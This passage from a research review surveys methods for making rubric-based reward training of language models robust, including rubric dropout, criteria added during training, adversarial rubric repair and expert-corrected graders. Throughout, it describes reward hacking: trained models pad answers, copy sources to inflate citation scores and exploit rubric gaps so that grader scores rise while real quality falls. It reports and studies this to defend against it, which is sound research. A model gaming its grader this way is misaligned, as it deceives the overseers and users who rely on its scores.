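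The link between presence criteria and worse answers is only a correlation. For the same question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (0.53), while absence criteria had no such relationship with length (−0.01). Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work an experiment that would train one model on the existing weights and another on rubrics with more weight on errors. They also trained each combination of field and grader only once, so some differences between runs may be due to chance.

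*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly tested what the rubric rewards by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test or deleting the most important recommendation changed it by less than a point, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. The incentive to add content therefore exists before any training.

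They also trained a small model on medical rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physician-validated consensus criteria, which they kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to get help not be buried in text.

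The researchers attribute the loss in quality to the way rubrics add up points, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed decision. When they kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only for complete groups of criteria, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. The scoring formula therefore explains part of the loss, and missing criteria may explain some of the rest. The full method also adds clauses that void a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria, still well below the untrained model.

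### Rubric Dropout

A remedy for grader failure has to reduce what the model gains from the grader's mistakes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores remain comparable.

Scoring answers on a random subset of the criteria does not change which answers the training favours on average, but it makes an advantage that depends on one criterion less reliable. Suppose one answer leads by 5 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of five. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 2.5 points. The first lead is either 5 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2.5, while the second lead's is about 1.1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less consistent reward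 than an answer that is better in several ways.

The team trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the answers to other questions. These are Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
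| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

The medical results are also fragile. The largest gain, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without. A second run with dropout, reported in the appendix, scored 23.1. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared at all three model sizes.

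Early stopping might work just as well as dropout. The best medical scores with and without dropout were nearly identical, and both were higher than the average late in training with dropout. A developer who can identify the peak may not need dropout, but it is a useful safeguard for one who can't. Dropout also can't fix rubric failure, because it doesn't add missing criteria.

### Adding criteria during training

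When a rubric fails, it needs new or better criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. It pairs answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the rubric does not cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into new criteria, adding about eight per question.

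The table compares an untrained model with models trained on human-written rubrics, with and without the added criteria. The first two rows are for training on general questions and the last two for training on science and mathematics.

| | Untrained | Human rubrics only | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate adjusted for length (%) | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
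| Score on experts' rubrics | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |

On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, human rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. The added criteria brought a real improvement of only about 2 points.

The study also suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues' reversal is not inevitable. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared science and mathematics answers without a rubric and chose the model trained on experts' fixed rubrics over the untrained one 51.8% of the time, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Those rubrics penalized specific errors. The grader was also instructed to ignore length, which may account for some of the difference.

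A model that adds criteria without supervision can also add false ones. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and a new criterion could reward it for saying that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would train the model to make a false claim.

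### Evolving rubrics

Looking up the facts first should reduce that risk. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial criteria from search results, and these stayed in use throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 read several of the model's answers and the sources the model had found, then added criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, if the model began copying its sources word for word to improve its citation score, a new criterion could penalise the copying. To limit the number of added criteria, the system kept those on which the answers' scores differed most.

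This mainly addresses rubric failure, but it may also help the grader, because a criterion that contains the right fact is easier to apply. During this training, the model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, and its HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8. Those gains also include the effect of separate rewards for searching and citing, so they do not show how much the evolving rubrics contributed.

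Keeping the criteria that best separate the answers may have a drawback, because the answers may differ most on a criterion that the model is just learning to exploit. In the dropout study, a method that gave more weight to criteria that separate answers well scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. That was a single run, and the method added no new criteria, so the result may not apply to DR Tulu. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* also warns that criteria can drift from their original purpose when a rubric and a model keep changing in response to each other.

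### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding gaps in a rubric before training starts. A model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second check confirms that the fault is serious, the system revises the rubric for up to seven rounds, until the bad answer fails. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer earned full marks because the original rubric checked only the name.

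The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible faults instead of writing the bad answers. On one of the tests, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria. In training, RubricArmor produced the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, including all those that adjusted for length or style.

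These results are only indirect evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking, because the team did not track whether rubric scores and quality diverged during training. None of the nine test sets was specifically about medicine or law. The same inexpensive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the bad answers, confirmed their faults and repaired the rubrics. It can catch an answer that places Paris in Asia, but if it wrongly classes a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will neither deliberately put that error in a bad answer nor flag it as a fault.

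## Stretching a small supply of expert grades and comments

A human expert could catch faults that RubricArmor's model misses, but could not score every answer during training. In Ye and Benton's method, a cheap grader scores every answer, while an expert comments on a small sample and corrects the grader when training starts to go wrong.

A strong model took the role of the expert. As in sandwiching, the model being trained is less capable than the expert, and the grader is another copy of that weaker model.

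| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Plan the best first experiment for a proposal in AI alignment research |
| Model in training, and grader | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training tasks | 500 | About 300 |

The expert writes a detailed critique of each answer and then gives it a score out of 100.

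### Train, stop and correct

In the simplest version, the expert's comments change only the grader's instructions:

1. The model in training writes new answers, and the expert comments on and scores a sample of them.
2. The expert model turns some of the comments into new instructions for the grader, such as a rubric. It writes 10 to 20 versions, and the three that agree best with the expert's scores grade together.
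3. The model trains on the grader's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores 100 new answers. If the average has held up, training continues from step 3. If it has clearly fallen, the process returns to step 1.

A falling expert score means that the model has learned to please the grader instead of writing better, which is a form of reward hacking. Ye and Benton found this hard to reverse, so it is important to stop training in time. With a plain grading prompt, the score began to fall within a few hundred training steps, and the timing varied even between runs on identical data.

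To choose between versions in step 2, they compare how the expert and the grader rank answers to the same task. A simplified calculation predicts the effect of training on a grader:

change in expert's score ∝ average of (expert's score relative to the group × grader's score relative to the group)

Suppose the expert scores three stories +10, 0 and −10 relative to their average, and the grader scores them +5, −5 and 0. Multiplying the two scores for each story gives 50, 0 and 0. The total is positive, so training on the grader's scores should raise the expert's score too. In practice this prediction was too optimistic, so the expert still has to check. It often stayed positive while the expert's score was falling, perhaps because faults such as incoherent or overlong text can appear suddenly.

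### Performance gap recovered

Ye and Benton measure success by performance gap recovered, a percentage calculated the same way as for sandwiching. Here 0% is the model's score before training and 100% is its score after training directly on the expert's scores.

Direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. If stories averaged 40 before training, direct training would raise the average to 79. A method that raised it to 60 would recover 20 of those 39 points, or 51% of the gap.

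Other studies set the zero point differently. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a strong model learns from a weaker one, and zero is the weaker model's own performance. Its reported 97% is therefore not comparable with the figures below.

The top of Ye and Benton's scale also depends partly on judgment. Long training on the expert's scores led to mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so they chose by hand when to stop training. The collapse shows that even the expert's score is a proxy reward, and no human read the stories or plans to check that higher scores meant better writing.

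### Rubrics written from ten answers

| Method | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with the expert's own grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics written from expert comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on comments, smaller batches | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on comments, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

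For stories, a rubric worked clearly better than the plain prompt. The expert model wrote each rubric from 10 stories and two critiques of each story, its own and the weak grader's, so that the rubric could cover what the grader missed. Almost all the gain came from the first round. In later rounds, the grader gave most stories nearly full marks even with a new rubric, much as Canvas's later clinical notes scored nearly full marks under its rubrics.

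The whole run used about 3,000 expert samples, mostly for measurement. Comparing the candidate rubrics took 800 graded stories, and each check for a falling score took another 100. At ten minutes per story, grading 3,000 samples would take a human expert about three months of full-time work. A stopping test that needs fewer samples might save more of that time than a better way to write rubrics.

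For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the plain prompt. The 4-percentage-point gap between them is less than one point on the expert's scale, so they are best treated as equal. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models benefit less from explicit guidance. This is plausible, since Haiku 4.5 could probably write most of a general rubric for experiments unaided.

Rubrics for research plans can help when they contain something the grader doesn't know. Goel and colleagues took their criteria from finished papers. A small model's plans met 29.7% of the criteria after training with both goal-specific criteria and general guidelines, compared with 20.9% after training with the guidelines alone. This comparison is biased towards the specific criteria, because the plans were scored on the same kind of criteria. Ye and Benton also tried separate grading instructions for each proposal,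 written from two to six expert comments, but saw no improvement, so specific instructions are apparently not enough on their own.

Showing the grader complete examples of the expert's grading mostly didn't help either. The exception was giving it separate examples for each story topic, which recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 samples.

### Fine-tuning the grader

Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights instead of its instructions, training it to reproduce the expert's critique and score. The grader gets a new batch of comments every few hundred steps.

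For stories, recovering the whole gap took 20,000 comments at the start and 10,000 in each later round. Starting with 3,000 and adding 1,500 per round recovered about 80%, as did tripling both amounts. Ye and Benton attribute the missing 20% to unstable training. For plans, 3,000 comments at the start and 1,500 per later round were enough to recover the whole gap. Much smaller batches may not work, because fine-tuning on a few samples initially made the grader agree less with the expert.

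These savings are large, but the remaining work would still take people a long time. Goel and colleagues allowed their experts 45 minutes to compare two research plans. At half that time per plan, the first 3,000 comments alone would take 1,125 hours, five times as long as their whole human study. Counting samples also assumes that a score and a written critique take equal effort.

### Comments against scores

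To find out what the comments contribute, Ye and Benton trained another grader to predict only the expert's score for a story. This grader had as much data as the version that recovered the full gap, but the expert's score began to fall within 200 steps in every round. Each update made the grader agree with the expert again, but further training soon undid that agreement.

The reverse test used the comments without the scores. The grader wrote its own assessment of a story while reading the expert's comment. The researchers threw out assessments that mentioned the comment, then trained the grader to write the remaining ones without seeing it. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as using comments and scores together. The result is useful because human experts may agree on what is wrong with an answer even when their scores differ.

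The first test makes comments look somewhat more valuable than they are. The score-only grader produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, so some of their robustness may come from reasoning before scoring.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, ran a fairer comparison with comments written by people. Both of their graders wrote a critique before choosing the better of two answers. One earned its reward only for choosing correctly, and the other earned extra for making the same main points as a human critique. Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8%, but that is not the average of its seven results.)

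The difference was larger when the graders were used to train another model. Four leading models compared the resulting answers and preferred those produced by training with the comment-trained grader 52% of the time, against 39% for the other grader, with the rest tied. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that graders with similar accuracy can differ greatly as sources of training rewards.

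Comments help because a grader choosing between two answers can be right for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues compared graders' critiques with human ones in cases where the grader had chosen correctly. The grader's critique was flawed in 26% of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised grader. Rewarding only the choice reinforces these flawed critiques along with the sound ones.

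Written reasons can improve rubrics as well. At Netflix, a model grader checks short texts that explain why the service recommends a title, and human raters give a reason whenever they reject one. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, had a model rewrite the rubrics using either the raters' verdicts alone or their verdicts and reasons. Adding the reasons helped the grader catch more bad texts on two of three criteria. On one of those two, every rewrite based on verdicts alone made the grader catch fewer bad texts than it had with the original rubric. On the third, the original rubric was already nearly perfect, and the two methods did equally well.

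### Which answers the expert should see

Ye and Benton tested two ways to spend scarce expert time on the most informative answers, and neither brought the grader's scores closer to the expert's than random selection did. One method picked the answers whose grades varied most when the grader scored them repeatedly, and the other picked those on which grader and expert disagreed most. Results differed more between two prompts written from the same answers than between selection methods.

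The test covered only the story task and only graders that learn from their instructions, which can take in just 5 to 10 commented answers at a time. The disagreement method also can't save much expert time, because the expert has to grade the whole pool before anyone can find the disagreements.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models trained on pairs of answers. Using the model's own uncertainty to help choose pairs gave no consistent advantage over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some severe failures in the weakest model tested. In this study too, models supplied the labels.

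I would be more cautious about applying this result to medicine, where answers can contain rare, dangerous errors that have no close equivalent in stories. If 1% of answers contain such an error, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the expert can't comment on an error that isn't in the sample.

### Correcting the grader more than once

Repeated correction matters because training changes the answers the grader has to judge. Ye and Benton saved the fine-tuned story grader from each round and used each one to train a new model from scratch. The second- and third-round graders recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from an untrained model's stories, did not.

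All three graders agreed about equally with the expert on early stories. On stories written after several hundred steps of training, the later graders agreed with the expert more. They had also seen more comments, but the pattern suggests they mainly needed comments on the kind of stories that training produces. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with a model that predicted how well a grader's critiques would match human ones. It gradually lost accuracy when they left it fixed but stayed accurate when they kept updating it.

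Evidence from the research plans is weaker. Later rounds often did little to improve agreement with the expert, so most of the improvement may have come from the first batch of comments.

Netflix also checks its grader after deployment. During tests, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts a week, and their majority verdict is the reference. To pass, the grader must score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater on each measure. For example, if three raters match the majority on 90%, 94% and 95% of texts, the grader must match it on at least about 88%. If they match it on 75%, 85% and 92%, the pass mark falls to about 67%.

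The rule keeps a difficult week from counting against the grader, but it also lowers the standard when the raters are careless. The grader never failed in the five-week trial, so the repair process has not been tested in live use. Reviewers still found faults that the agreement figures did not show, such as comparisons between stand-up shows that shared tags but came from very different cultures. Kong and colleagues have experts revise the guidelines when faults recur, which changes the standard for both the raters and the grader.

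### A model in place of the expert

Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified substitute for a human expert, and that they studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. A human specialist would differ from Claude Opus in several ways that affect the results.

One advantage of model graders is consistency. Opus 4.1's scores varied by only about 5 points when it graded the same plan repeatedly, whereas experts often disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), two halves of a group of expert reviewers agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas were among the best or worst, where chance would give 50%. The 105 researchers in *Ideation Arena* (2026) agreed on 56.8% of comparisons of overall quality, though their Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.60 suggests better agreement. If human scores for one plan varied by 15 points instead of 5, the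 average of nine human scores would be as precise as one score from the model.

Inconsistent experts may also produce graders that are easier to exploit. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that quality eventually fell as training on human preferences continued. Training on preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt did not have this effect, but the decline appeared once the researchers varied the simulated graders and added random errors. Ye and Benton's graders might therefore fail sooner if trained on human judgments.

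The expert in the research-plan test, Opus 4.5, is also similar in kind to the grader. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of published papers. Opus 4.5 did about as well as the best human reviewer of each paper. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, and the AI reviewers shared weaknesses such as a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions.

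Haiku 4.5 may learn easily from Opus 4.5 because it already flags many of the same things. That could also partly explain why a plain prompt recovered 39% of the gap for plans but only 8% for stories, where the grader came from a different company. A specialist whose concerns are less familiar to the grader might have to write more comments to get the same result.

A human would also tire of writing thousands of long critiques. The rubric method requires less writing from people, since a model could still draft the 20 candidate rubrics from a few human comments, but people would have to grade the hundreds of answers used to choose among the rubrics.

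The savings could shrink further in fields that depend on facts, because a comment that a drug interacts with grapefruit juice applies to far fewer answers than a comment that a story relies on clichés. The 10-fold and 20-fold savings are therefore the results least certain to hold in medicine or law. Comments are more likely to keep their advantage over bare verdicts, because Wang and colleagues and Netflix both found that advantage with comments written by people, although neither group worked in such a specialist field.
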